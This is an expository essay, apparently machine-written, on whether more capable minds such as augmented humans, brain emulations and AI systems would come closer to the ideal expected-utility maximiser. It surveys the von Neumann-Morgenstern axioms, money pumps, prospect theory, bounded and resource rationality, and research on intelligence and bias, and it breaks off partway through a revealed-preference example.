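# Whether enhanced minds would be more like rational agents than humans

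## What an ideal rational agent is, and what counts as an enhanced mind

Decision theory studies how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. Its central concept is the ideal rational agent, whose beliefs obey probability theory and whose choices maximise expected utility. Humans are not much like this. They make contradictory choices, change their goals, and make reasoning errors regular enough for psychologists to predict. Since the 1950s, economists, psychologists and philosophers, and later AI researchers, have argued about why. They have also asked whether a mind much more capable than ours would come to resemble the ideal agent, keep these human traits, or become something different from both.

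A good deal depends on what counts as resemblance, and on which sort of capable mind one has in view.

### Expected utility

The expected utility of an act is the average of the values an agent gives to its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In symbols:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o. P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of o, a number that measures how much the agent values it.

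The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but encumbered has a utility of 5, being wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the walker still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now yields 4.4 and taking it 4, so the walker should leave it. Utilities therefore have to represent the size of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order.

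Utility is different from both money and self-interest, though people often confuse them. Daniel Bernoulli pointed out in 1738 that a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000 while a pauper should not, because the same sum is worth less to someone who already has plenty. An agent can also maximise expected utility while giving everything it has to charity.

Philosophers mostly treat the theory as an account of how one ought to choose. Classical economists often used it to describe or predict how people do choose, but it predicts badly in many real situations. One way to put the question about more capable minds is whether the theory would predict their choices any better.

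### The four axioms and the theorem

Why should anyone's choices take this particular mathematical form? The standard answer comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who in the 1940s derived it from four conditions on preference. They had their agent choose between lotteries, meaning options that yield given outcomes with given probabilities. In words, the conditions (axioms) are these:

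- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if the agent ranks B between A and C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it still prefers A to B when someone mixes the same chance of a third thing into both.

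Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The converse also holds.

The proof shows how to build the function. Suppose an agent likes coffee best, then tea, then water. We can give coffee a utility of 1 and water a utility of 0. To find the utility of tea, we compare tea for certain with a gamble between coffee and water. Continuity guarantees that at some chance of coffee the agent is indifferent between the two. If that chance is 0.7, the utility of tea is 0.7. Independence then lets us replace tea with that gamble in any lottery, so the agent values an even chance of tea or water the same as a 0.35 chance of coffee and water otherwise. Every lottery over the three drinks can be converted into a chance of coffee in this way, and the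 agent prefers the lottery with the larger chance. The end points of 1 and 0 are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, but the agent's preferences determine the rest of the scale.

None of this concerns how the agent works inside. The coffee drinker need not store the number 0.7, multiply anything, or have heard of probability. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that one can represent such an agent as maximising expected utility. It takes a further step to conclude that the agent really has those utilities and uses them to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this step the Reality Condition and reports that several philosophers reject it. They object that one can also describe the same preferences as those of an agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability and who maximises something other than expected utility, so the choices alone cannot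 show which description is true.

### The money pump

The theorem does not explain why an agent should satisfy the axioms. The best-known argument that it should is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own standards.

Suppose an agent holds A and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A trader offers C in exchange for A and a fee of 1. The agent prefers C, so it pays. For the same reason, it then pays 1 to trade C for B, and another 1 to trade B for A. After three trades the agent holds A again and is 3 poorer, and the trader can start over.

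Preferences like these are more reasonable than they look. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, describes an academic choosing between a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic will give up $500 in salary to move up one rank, but prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship because it pays $1,000 more. A dean who charges $20 a swap can therefore collect $60 over three swaps and leave the academic with the original contract.

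The academic could foresee the later trades, and Gustafsson accepts that this defeats the simple version of the argument. An agent that knows the whole sequence in advance can reason backwards from the last trade. It sees that if it ever holds B, it will pay to get A back, so taking B means ending up with A minus a fee. It prefers C to that, so it stops at C after one trade.

But a cleverer trader can exploit the foresight itself. The trader first asks for a small fee to let the agent keep A and go home. If the agent refuses, the trader will offer B in exchange for A, and if it refuses that, C in exchange for A. The agent knows it would take C at the last stage, so at the middle stage it would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the start, then, it is choosing between B and A minus the fee. It pays the fee, although it could have kept A for free by declining all three offers.

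Gustafsson argues that there are compelling money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, and something close to one for continuity. Other philosophers are less convinced, especially about completeness. There are also cases where breaking an axiom seems reasonable, so a mind that departs from the ideal agent has not necessarily made a mistake. Warren Quinn imagined a man wired to a machine with a dial that goes from 0 to 1,000 and can't be turned back. Each notch adds an imperceptible amount of pain and earns him $10,000. It seems reasonable for him to prefer each notch to the one before, and also to prefer 0 to 1,000, where he would be in agony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality but names four standing challenges to it: infinite values,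 goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

### How people depart from it

Some human departures from the ideal are hard to defend, however. A standard example is a pair of problems that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In the first, participants imagine that they have received 1,000 on top of whatever they own, and choose between a 50% chance of another 1,000 and a sure 500. Most take the sure 500. In the second, they imagine that they have received 2,000 instead, and choose between a 50% chance of losing 1,000 and a sure loss of 500. Most take the gamble.

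In both problems, a person ends up 1,000 or 2,000 richer with equal probability if they gamble, and 1,500 richer if they take the safe option. An agent that cares only about the final sum can choose the safe option in both problems or the gamble in both, and either is compatible with expected utility. But no utility function over final sums allows a strict preference for the safe option in one problem and the gamble in the other. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, count that switch as a clear violation of the theory. Kahneman and Tversky explained it by proposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and tend to play safe with gains and take risks to avoid losses.

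In the original experiment, separate groups answered the two problems, so the researchers could not observe the same person switching. But if most of a population would play safe in one problem and most would gamble in the other, at least some people must do both. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020), Ruggeri and colleagues gave problems from the 1979 paper to 4,098 people in 19 countries, and every participant answered all of them. The results replicated for 94% of the items, with somewhat weaker effects.

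One could still defend the switchers by arguing that 1,500 after a gain and 1,500 after a loss are different outcomes, which a person may value differently. But if there is no limit on how finely we can distinguish outcomes, any sequence of choices maximises some utility function, and the theory rules nothing out. Gustafsson's rule is that two outcomes count as different only if a rational agent could care about the difference. That seems right, but it means we have to decide what is worth caring about before we can call a pattern of choices incoherent. This is usually easy with people, but it might not be with a mind very unlike ours.

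### Four ways of being like a rational agent

When someone predicts that more capable minds will be "more rational", they may have any of four things in mind.

The most familiar is having accurate beliefs, which means expecting what actually happens and making few errors of inference. The definition of the ideal agent doesn't require accuracy, only that the agent's beliefs be consistent with each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls this a minimal account of rationality because it sets aside whether the agent's beliefs are reasonable and its desires appropriate. A man who is certain that the moon landings were faked, and bets accordingly, can satisfy every axiom.

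Preference coherence is the degree to which choices fit one consistent ranking or utility function. The four axioms concern this coherence, and people who switch in the 1979 problems lack it. A mind can be accurate without having coherent preferences, in practice as well as in principle. Bini and colleagues gave classic psychology questions to language models, which are artificial systems trained to predict text and usually also to follow instructions. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus gave mostly rational answers to the questions about beliefs, but it answered four of the six questions about preferences as most humans do, contrary to expected utility theory.

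Goal coherence is the degree to which an agent's activities serve one stable set of goals. A person's choices might be perfectly consistent on any given day while her ambitions change every month, so that each month's work undoes the last. She would have preference coherence but very little goal coherence. The money pumps above do not apply to her changing ambitions, because they require the agent's preferences to stay fixed during the trading. The opposite case is fairly common. A researcher may spend forty years trying to cure one disease and still choose inconsistently on Kahneman and Tversky's problems.

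The last consideration is internal structure, meaning whether the mind has explicit beliefs about the world and explicit goals, and plans by working out which acts would achieve those goals. This structure is separate from how well a mind acts. In chess, for example, programmers have compiled tables that list a best move for every position with only a few pieces left. A program that looks up its moves in these tables pursues a single goal flawlessly without doing any planning during the game. A beginner plays badly even though she wants to win and plans her moves by imagining her opponent's replies.

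Researchers can usually observe a system's behaviour more easily than its internal structure. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) propose a definition of goal-directedness that deliberately makes no assumptions about a system's internals. It depends on how well the system's behaviour can be modelled as near-optimal for some sparse reward function, a scoring rule that gives points in only a few situations, so that scoring well means steering towards them over many steps. Their measure is the ratio of how likely the behaviour would be if it came from pursuing such a reward to how likely it would be if it came from a less goal-directed source, such as random choice. In toy environments with ten states, behaviour rated as more goal-directed tended to avoid staying put and to pass through states that left more options open. The approach borrows from the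 philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that treating something as having beliefs and desires is a stance justified by how well it predicts. This is a sensible way to measure goal coherence, but a high score would not show whether the system plans or looks up stored responses.

That difference matters most in untested situations. If the rules change, the chess table becomes useless, but a planner can still work out what to do.

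### Three kinds of enhanced mind

An enhanced mind is any mind with capacities well beyond those of present humans. The three kinds discussed in the literature differ in how much of the human brain they keep.

An augmented human is a person whose cognitive abilities have improved through drugs, genetics, implants or other means. Such a person keeps nearly all the features of an ordinary human mind. A drug that sharpens memory acts on the brain that evolution produced and leaves its appetites, moods and habits of judgement in place. Even an implant has to work alongside them.

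An emulation is a computer simulation that reproduces the organisation of a particular human brain in enough detail to think and act as that person would. Nobody has yet made one of a human being. A faithful emulation would start with all its original's inconsistencies, and would presumably take the sure 500 and then gamble over the loss, as the original did. But its operators could run it faster, copy it, or alter parts of it, which is far harder with a living brain.

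An artificial system keeps no part of the human brain, but it could still pick up human habits of choice through training. Language models learn from text that humans wrote, and their developers commonly train them further on human judgements of their answers. A program that learned a game purely by playing against itself would not pick up human habits in this way.

All three would still have finite time and computing power, unlike the ideal agent. The study of bounded rationality starts from these limits. Much greater capability would probably bring more accurate beliefs, at least on average. It is less clear whether it would also bring coherent preferences, coherent goals, or an inner architecture of explicit beliefs, goals and plans, and whether the answer would be the same for a person with an implant as for a machine that never had a brain.

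## How limits on time and computation shape human thinking, 1955 to 2022

The oldest reason to expect enhanced minds to be more rational is that people seem to make errors because they have limited time to decide, can hold only a few things in mind at once, and find calculation tiring. If so, a mind with more time and computing power should come closer to the ideal rational agent. This argument is reasonable, but it explains some human errors much better than others.

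### Simon and satisficing

Economists in the early 1950s usually assumed that people know their options, have stable preferences and can calculate which option is best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon replied that there was no evidence people can perform these calculations in situations of any complexity. He proposed asking what it would mean for an organism with limited knowledge and ability to choose sensibly.

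One of Simon's examples is chess. He estimated that sixteen moves from the middle of a game, eight by each player, can be played in about 10²⁴ legal ways. Players ignore nearly all of them. They pick out some positions that they would clearly win and look for a move that leads to one of these however the opponent replies. When Simon tried this on two positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each. The method finds a good move, but not necessarily the best one.

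Another example is a man selling his house, who receives offers one at a time and must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. He decides that $15,000 is acceptable and takes the first offer that reaches it. If good offers come easily, he raises his standard, and if they don't, he lowers it. The usual name for this strategy is satisficing, which goes back to a 1956 paper by Simon.

Simon also worked out what a perfectly rational seller would do. On each day, the seller should accept any offer above what he can expect to get by refusing it and continuing optimally. Suppose he must sell within three days and gets one offer a day, equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000. The third day's offer is worth $15,000 on average, so on the second day he should accept anything above $15,000. Reaching the second day is therefore worth $16,250 on average, so on the first day he should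 accept anything above that. A seller who follows this rule gets $16,953 on average. One who holds out for $15,000 on both days gets $16,875, only $78 less.

The satisficer also needs much less information, since following the perfect rule requires knowing the probability of every offer on every later day. But he does need a sensible standard, because he would average only $15,855 if he held out for $19,000.

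Simon separated two questions that people still confuse: how an organism should behave given its limits, and how to raise its capabilities so that it can act more rationally by the standard of a fuller model. His paper is mostly about the first question, while enhancement concerns the second. More computing power would not obviously solve one of the difficulties he described. A person comparing two jobs on salary, climate and prestige may have no common measure for the three, and so may be unable to rank the jobs. More thought could help her discover what she wants, but it could also give her more detail about the three without making them comparable.

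### The best use of a limited mind

Satisficing doesn't specify how good is good enough or how long to keep looking. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian offered a more exact standard. A program is bounded-optimal for a given machine if no other program the machine could run would do better in the machine's environment. For example, a car's computer that has a tenth of a second to react to an obstacle can't evaluate every possible manoeuvre. But at least one of the programs it could run avoids the most harm, and that program is bounded-optimal even if it sometimes brakes when it should have swerved.

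A limited machine can meet this standard, because the definition compares its program only with others that the same machine could run. Russell and Subramanian claimed that one can construct programs that provably meet it. They also suggested characterising artificial intelligence as the study of bounded optimality, though they were less sure that this suggestion would last.

The best way to think therefore depends on the hardware, so a rule that is optimal for a slow machine may be a poor choice for a fast one.

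Psychologists later applied the same idea to people under the name of resource rationality. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, assess heuristics, which are rules of thumb that use only some of the available information and take little calculation. In simplified form, the value of a heuristic h is:

V(h) = E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of h]

E is the average over what might happen, u(result of h) is the utility of the decision the heuristic produces, and the cost includes whatever else the person could have done with the time and attention. A resource-rational person uses the heuristic with the highest V. An ideal rational agent would consider only the first term, because its cost of thinking is zero.

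Several familiar biases look less foolish once we account for the time and effort that thinking takes. Consumers often fail to become more frugal as their bank balance falls, although they could check it for free. If attention is scarce, it may be sensible to check only occasionally. People also tend to focus on the best and worst outcomes, which can lead them to buy lottery tickets or fear flying. Lieder and Griffiths suggest this may come from directing limited attention to the possibilities that matter most.

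On their account, evolution, childhood development and learning have mostly settled in advance which rules people use. They don't claim that anyone calculates V(h) before choosing. This weakens the simplest version of the scarcity argument. If someone's working memory doubled overnight, she would still have the rules of thumb that suited her old memory. She would become more rational only as she learned better rules, or as someone taught or installed them.

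It is also too early to know how well people use the resources they have, according to Lieder and Griffiths, who describe an experimental result that suggests people do not use them optimally. In simple perceptual tasks, such as judging which way a cloud of dots is moving, people gather more evidence before answering than would earn them the most points per second. Psychologists had more often accused people of deciding too quickly.

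Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, complains that a method for building models is sometimes treated as a claim that humans really are resource-rational. The complaint seems fair. When a model's predictions fail, the method allows researchers to revise their assumptions about how much time and computation thinking takes. With enough freedom to choose those assumptions, one could describe almost any blunder as the best use of a limited brain, just as one could defend any sequence of choices by distinguishing the outcomes finely enough. Such an explanation is informative only when researchers can measure these demands separately, or predict what people will do when the demands change.

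### How many times to think before acting

In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) worked out such predictions for a very simple kind of thinking. For example, a driver has to choose between a bridge and a tunnel. Everything she knows, properly weighed, gives the bridge a 70% chance of being faster today. But she can't weigh it all at once. She can only imagine one possible state of the traffic at a time, and each imagined state, or sample, has a 70% chance of favouring the bridge. She takes k samples and follows the majority.

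An ideal agent would choose the bridge every time and be right 70% of the time. If q is the chance that a majority of the driver's samples favour the bridge, she is right with probability:

accuracy = 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q)

With one sample, q is 0.7 and her accuracy is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. With three samples, q rises to 0.784 and her accuracy to 0.614. With five, her accuracy is 0.635.

Suppose she scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and loses a fixed amount for each sample she takes. (Vul and colleagues use lost time instead of a fixed deduction, which makes the arithmetic longer.) The last two columns give her accuracy minus the total deduction for her samples.

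| Samples | Chance of choosing the bridge | Accuracy | Net value at 0.02 per sample | Net value at 0.002 per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.580 | 0.560 | 0.578 |
| 3 | 78% | 0.614 | 0.554 | 0.608 |
| 5 | 84% | 0.635 | 0.535 | 0.625 |
| 15 | 95% | 0.680 | 0.380 | 0.650 |
| 25 | 98% | 0.693 | 0.193 | 0.643 |
| No limit | 100% | 0.700 | – | – |

If each sample carries a penalty of 0.02, going from one sample to three adds 0.034 to a person's accuracy but 0.04 to the penalty, so she should stop at one. If the penalty is 0.002 per sample, fifteen samples are best.

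The smaller penalty for each sample makes the driver more accurate and much more consistent. If she faced the same choice twice with the same knowledge, she would choose differently 42% of the time with one sample and less than 10% of the time with fifteen. If the penalty fell by another factor of ten, to 0.0002, she should take 37 samples and would contradict herself about 1% of the time. Her beliefs and desires are the same throughout, so at least some of what looks like a lack of preference coherence could disappear just because the penalty for thinking fell. An emulation that ran ten times as fast as its original would get this benefit if it still had to act at the ordinary pace of the world.

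Accuracy improves more slowly. When the price falls from 0.002 to 0.0002, accuracy rises only from 0.680 to 0.698. The driver cannot exceed 0.70 by thinking more, and would need a traffic report to do better.

More thinking can even make decisions worse. Suppose the bridge has a 70% chance of being faster, but the driver vividly remembers one dreadful jam there, so only 40% of the situations she imagines favour it. With one sample she chooses the bridge 40% of the time. With fifteen she chooses it about 21% of the time, and her chance of picking the faster route falls from 46% to 38.5%. Extra samples make her choices more consistent by reducing chance errors, but they also make her follow the bias in her samples more reliably. The scarcity argument is therefore strong for random mistakes but weak for systematic ones, unless the extra capacity also helps the agent notice what is distorting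 its judgement.

Some evidence suggests that people think in samples. When psychologists say that a cake has been in the oven for 45 minutes and ask how long it will bake in total, the typical answer is close to what ideal inference would give. But individual answers vary about as much as real baking times do, as if each person had recalled one or a few cakes. When people bet repeatedly on which of two options will pay off, they often choose each about as often as it pays off, although always choosing the better one would earn more. With odds of 70 to 30, this habit gives an accuracy of 0.58, the same as the driver's result with one sample.

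People who sample sensibly should take more samples when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues looked for this in 25 published experiments and found a correlation of 0.61 between the stakes and the number of samples inferred from people's choices. The experiments differed in many other ways, so the correlation could have another cause, but it is the right kind of evidence because it bears directly on whether people change how much they think when the value of thinking changes.

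Their calculations also indicate that very little thinking is often enough. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, taking a single sample is best when acting takes less than ten times as long as sampling. Someone who decides quickly and inconsistently may gain more over a lifetime than someone who deliberates over everything.

### A short life, one brain and no way to copy it

Thomas Griffiths, a psychologist who worked on both the sampling paper and resource rationality, has extended this reasoning from single decisions to human intelligence as a whole. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), he begins with the limits each person faces, which are a finite lifetime, one brain of fixed capacity, and no way to copy its contents directly into another. He argues that these limits account for abilities we tend to regard as part of intelligence itself.

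A limited lifetime forces people to learn from few examples. Someone who needed to see thousands of tigers before recognising one would be killed before learning to do so. Even a whole lifetime of learning provides much less than a million hours of experience. A learner with so little data needs strong inductive biases, which are tendencies to favour some conclusions before the data are conclusive. Machines can often use more data instead. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 on more than 400 billion fragments of text, and Griffiths calculates that a person speaking continuously would need over 5,000 years to produce as many words.

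The length of a life also affects when to stop exploring. Trying an unfamiliar restaurant gives a diner information for later visits, so it is worth more to someone with many dinners ahead. This would explain why people explore more when young and rely more on what they know when old. In a mind that expected to last thousands of years, this shift should come much later, and the pressure to jump to conclusions from a few cases should be weaker.

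Limited computation leads people to break problems into parts. Any position of a Rubik's cube can be solved in at most 20 moves, but finding the shortest solution means consulting a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves and work through subgoals such as completing one side, a method that fits in a short booklet. Go experts have found the play of some programs alien because they can't tell what a given move is for. According to Griffiths, the program chooses such a move because it slightly improves the chance of winning many steps later, without achieving anything in particular along the way. A mind with far more computation should therefore rely less on subgoals and on some of the heuristics that cause errors. It would be closer to the ideal agent in what it achieved, but people might find its purposes harder to recognise.

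People cannot copy knowledge directly to one another, which is why they rely on teaching and language and why culture accumulates slowly. They have to compress what they know into words and pictures, and each generation has to learn it again. Machines can transfer the results of learning directly, so a group of them might not need teaching or anything much like human language.

Griffiths gives stronger reasons to think that a mind could lack these traits than that it would. A system that doesn't need subgoals may still use them because its designers did, or because, like a language model, it learned from text by people who did. Some machines will also face the same limits as humans. Griffiths's example is a space probe, which has little power and a slow connection to Earth, and has to make sense of an unfamiliar place by itself. It might well need to think somewhat like a human.

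### When ignoring information helps

A mind with great computing power may still have little data. Cosmologists have only one universe to observe, and a new employer has only a few weeks to decide whom to trust. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that when data are scarce, some heuristics beat fuller calculation, so people are often right to ignore information.

The more a method has to estimate from past cases, the more chances there are to mistake accidents for patterns. Suppose three forecasters predict whether it will rain tomorrow, in a place where rain is as likely as not. One is right 70% of the time, the other two are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The simple rule of following the majority is right 69.6% of the time. Someone who knew the three success rates could do slightly better by giving each forecaster the proper weight. The best forecaster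 would then outweigh the other two together, so this amounts to listening only to her, which is right 70% of the time.

If nobody knows the success rates, one has to guess from a week's forecasts who is best. A correct guess gains 0.4 percentage points over the majority rule, while a wrong guess loses 9.6. Guessing therefore beats the majority rule only if one picks the right forecaster more than 96% of the time. A week is far too short for that, so the majority rule is better, even though it ignores the track records.

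Counting votes is an example of tallying, one of three families of heuristics that Simsek and Buckmann examine in *Learning From Small Samples* (2015). One of the others relies on a single piece of information, and the other considers several pieces one at a time in a fixed order. The paper uses mathematical analysis and data to show that people or machines can make substantial progress in learning such rules from a few examples. That supports part of Gigerenzer's case, since a rule is useful in a new situation only if one can learn it before the situation passes.

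But the comparison is with calculations that treat unreliable estimates as reliable. An ideal agent would know how little a week of forecasts reveals. If it had no prior reason to favour any forecaster, it would at first give them nearly equal weight, and by its own expectations it would do at least as well on average as the majority rule. So Gigerenzer's argument gives little reason to think that greater capability would make a mind less like an ideal agent. It does suggest that a very capable mind would often behave as if it were following a simple rule of thumb, and would drop the rule once it had enough data.

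### Choices that no finite mind can make perfectly

Some decisions involve too many options to check them all. A shopper deciding whether to buy each of 300 products has 2³⁰⁰ possible baskets, or about 10⁹⁰. If the value of each product depends on what else is in the basket, she can't simply judge them one at a time. Greater speed hardly helps with checking every basket, because a mind that worked a thousand times faster could deal with only about ten more products in the same time.

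A cleverer method might avoid checking them all. In *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2021), the economist Modibo Camara studies when such a method can exist. He calls a way of choosing tractable if a computer can carry it out in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description, such as its square or cube. He then assumes some widely held conjectures in computer science. The best known is P ≠ NP, which implies that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but no fast general method for finding them.

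Camara proved that, if the conjectures are true, exact maximisation of expected utility is intractable for many utility functions. In the case where an agent's decisions are interchangeable, it is tractable only if the utility function splits into separate parts:

u(x₁, …, xₙ) = u₁(x₁) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

A utility function that splits into parts, each depending on the result of one decision, cannot represent some very ordinary preferences. For example, an investor may dislike risk and care about her total income from many assets. An extra $1,000 from one asset then matters less to her if the others have done well, so her utility does not split in this way. Among investors who care only about their total income, only those who are indifferent to risk can always maximise expected utility in reasonable time.

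The condition is somewhat looser when decisions are not interchangeable. Someone choosing where to live, whether to buy sunscreen and whether to buy a winter coat can work out the best purchases for each place, then compare the places. This is manageable because the purchases interact only through the choice of place. The problem becomes intractable when too many decisions affect each other directly.

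Camara's most surprising result is that, for many objectives that do not split up, an agent with realistic computing power has to give up either the expected-utility axioms or a guarantee of how good its results will be. If the agent maximises a simpler utility function in place of its true one, its choices satisfy the axioms, but it cannot guarantee itself any fixed share of the best achievable result, however small. Approximate methods can guarantee, say, half of the best result, but they violate the axioms, some by breaking continuity and others by choosing partly at random.

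People usually defend the axioms by arguing that an agent that breaks them does worse by its own standards. Here, insisting on following the axioms can have that same effect, which is probably the best reason to doubt that greater capability would make an agent fully ideal.

However, the result depends on unproved conjectures, although most computer scientists believe them. It also applies only to methods that must work for every set of options of a given kind, including the hardest ones. A capable mind might find excellent solutions to nearly all the problems it actually faces, and its departures from the axioms might be too small or too rare for anyone to exploit.

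An enhanced mind might also use different shortcuts from ours, because the best program depends on the machine that runs it. A mind with an enormous memory might look up an answer where a person would set a subgoal. If such a mind departs from expected utility because its problems are too large, its errors should appear in very large sets of related decisions. Anyone can work out Kahneman and Tversky's problems by hand, so intractability can't explain why people switch between the safe option and the gamble in them, and it gives a more capable mind no reason to do the same. If people switch because their mental resources are scarce, those with more resources should switch less often, which psychologists can test.

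## Whether more intelligent people are closer to ideal agents, 1999 to today

People already differ a good deal in memory, speed and reasoning ability, and intelligence tests measure these differences fairly well. Psychologists and economists have compared the choices of people with high and low scores to find out whether limited mental resources explain human errors. People with higher scores do somewhat better on average, but the size of their advantage depends on the kind of error and on how easy it is to notice the risk of making it.

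### Which biases shrink with ability

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West have done much of this work. They started from a dispute over what the famous experiments on bias had shown. When most participants give an answer that breaks a rule of probability or decision theory, they may be reasoning badly, they may have understood the question differently, or the experimenter may have chosen the wrong rule. Stanovich and West (2000), in *Individual differences in reasoning*, argued that differences between people can help settle such cases. If wrong answers are only slips of attention, people who slip on one problem should be no more likely than others to slip on the next. If wrong answers come from limited capacity, more able people should give the answer that follows the rule more often. If more able people give that answer less often, the experimenter may have chosen the wrong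 rule.

They had already tried a related test in *Discrepancies Between Normative and Descriptive Models of Decision Making* (1999). Participants read arguments for and against the standard answer. The idea was that people who understand a sound rule better should be more likely to follow it. The test is sensible, but agreement among intelligent people is fairly weak evidence for a rule, because they are also the people most likely to have learned it in a statistics class.

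*On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reports seven studies in which many classic biases did not correlate with cognitive ability. In a further experiment, more able participants did tend to avoid four biases. The table gives an everyday example of most of them.

| Bias | Example | Weaker in more able people? |
|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | Liking a treatment with "90% survival" more than one with "10% mortality" | No |
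| Anchoring | Making a higher estimate after seeing an irrelevant high number | No |
| Conjunction effect | Judging "a bank teller and feminist" more probable than "a bank teller" | No |
| Base-rate neglect | Ignoring how rare a disease is when interpreting a positive test | No |
| Sunk-cost effect | Sitting through a bad film because the ticket was expensive | No |
| Myside bias | Judging evidence less strictly when it supports one's own opinion | No |
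| Certainty effect | Giving extra weight to an outcome because it is certain | No |
| Denominator neglect | Preferring 8 winning tickets in 100 to 1 in 10 | Yes |
| Probability matching | Betting on each option about as often as it pays off | Yes |
| Belief bias | Accepting a bad argument because its conclusion is true | Yes |
| Matching bias | Testing a rule by checking only the cases it mentions | Yes |

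The certainty effect bears most directly on expected utility because it violates the independence axiom. In Kahneman and Tversky's version, most people prefer 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, but most also prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so an agent that satisfies the axiom would choose the 3,000 both times or the 4,000 both times. Stanovich and West found no correlation between ability and certainty effects of this kind.

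In a between-subjects experiment, each participant sees only one version of a problem and so can't compare the wordings. Half might read about survival and half about mortality, and the researchers check whether the difference between the two groups is smaller among people with higher test scores. In the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, Stanovich's research group says that framing, anchoring, conjunction effects and base-rate neglect are largely independent of intelligence in such experiments. The group reports correlations of 0.20 to 0.35 between intelligence and other tests of rational thinking. Even a correlation of 0.35 means that intelligence accounts for only about 12% of the variation in scores (0.35² ≈ 0.12).

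The between-subjects results are more than an artefact, because doctors rarely describe a treatment in both ways. A patient who hears about 90% survival therefore has to think of the 10% mortality unprompted. More able people seem no better at this, at least within the range of ability that the studies covered.

### Knowing a rule and noticing that it applies

Stanovich and West explain this pattern by describing what a person must do to avoid a bias. She must have learned the relevant rule and notice that the problem calls for it, instead of accepting the first answer that comes to mind. She must then keep that answer from distracting her while she works out a better one. Intelligence helps most with this last task, which can take a lot of working memory, but it makes little difference if she never notices that the problem calls for the rule.

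Belief bias is a good illustration. Consider the argument that all living things need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are living things. The conclusion is true but does not follow, which is obvious if you replace roses with steam engines. Researchers typically tell participants to judge only whether the conclusion follows. The hard part is setting aside what they know about roses, and more able people are better at this. In anchoring experiments, nobody tells participants to ignore the irrelevant number, and ability does not help.

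The same account suggests that ability should start to matter when an experimenter shows people both wordings of a framing problem or reminds them of the rule for combining probabilities. More able people should benefit more from this help. Extra thinking time should not help someone who has never learned the rule, because she would only apply her faulty method more carefully.

Ability may also affect which answer comes to mind first. *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?* (2018) tested people on problems in which the statistics supported one answer and a stereotype or prior belief supported another. Participants had to judge some problems by the statistics and others by belief. Those with less cognitive capacity did better when judging by belief, while those with more did better when judging by the statistics, whether or not they had a tight deadline. For the higher-capacity group, the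 statistics also interfered with judgments that were supposed to be based on belief. So at least some able people have good intuitions to begin with and don't need to correct bad ones. A mind that had practised the rules of probability enough might follow them without much effort.

A single bias problem is a poor measure of rationality, because a person may get it right by luck or wrong by misreading it. This noise makes correlations with intelligence look smaller than they are. Burgoyne and colleagues addressed this in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (2021) by estimating what several tests of each ability have in common. They found that rationality and intelligence were clearly related but far from identical.

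*Intelligence and Rationality*, a 2019 handbook chapter, argues that intelligence and rationality are separate in theory as well. People taking an intelligence test are given problems and told to do their best on them, whereas much of rationality is deciding, without being prompted, which problems deserve effort. If this is right, someone whose working memory doubled overnight would still need to learn better rules and get into the habit of noticing when they apply. But nothing in the argument suggests that either is hard to do, and an able person can often learn a rule in an afternoon.

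### How economists measure consistent choice

Most bias problems test for one mistake at a time. Economists test preference coherence more broadly, by looking for contradictions across a series of choices. They use revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people choose when the choice has consequences.

Suppose a shopper spends her whole budget of 10 on apples and pears on each of two days. On Monday, apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and she buys 2 apples and 4 pears. On Tuesday, apples cost 2 and pears cost 1, and she buys 4 apples and 2 pears.

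On Monday, however, Tuesday's basket would have cost her 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 8. She could have bought it and kept 2, so she seems to like Monday's basket better. On Tuesday, Monday's basket would also have cost 8, so by the same reasoning she seems to like Tuesday's basket better. No utility function under which more fruit is better can produce both choices.

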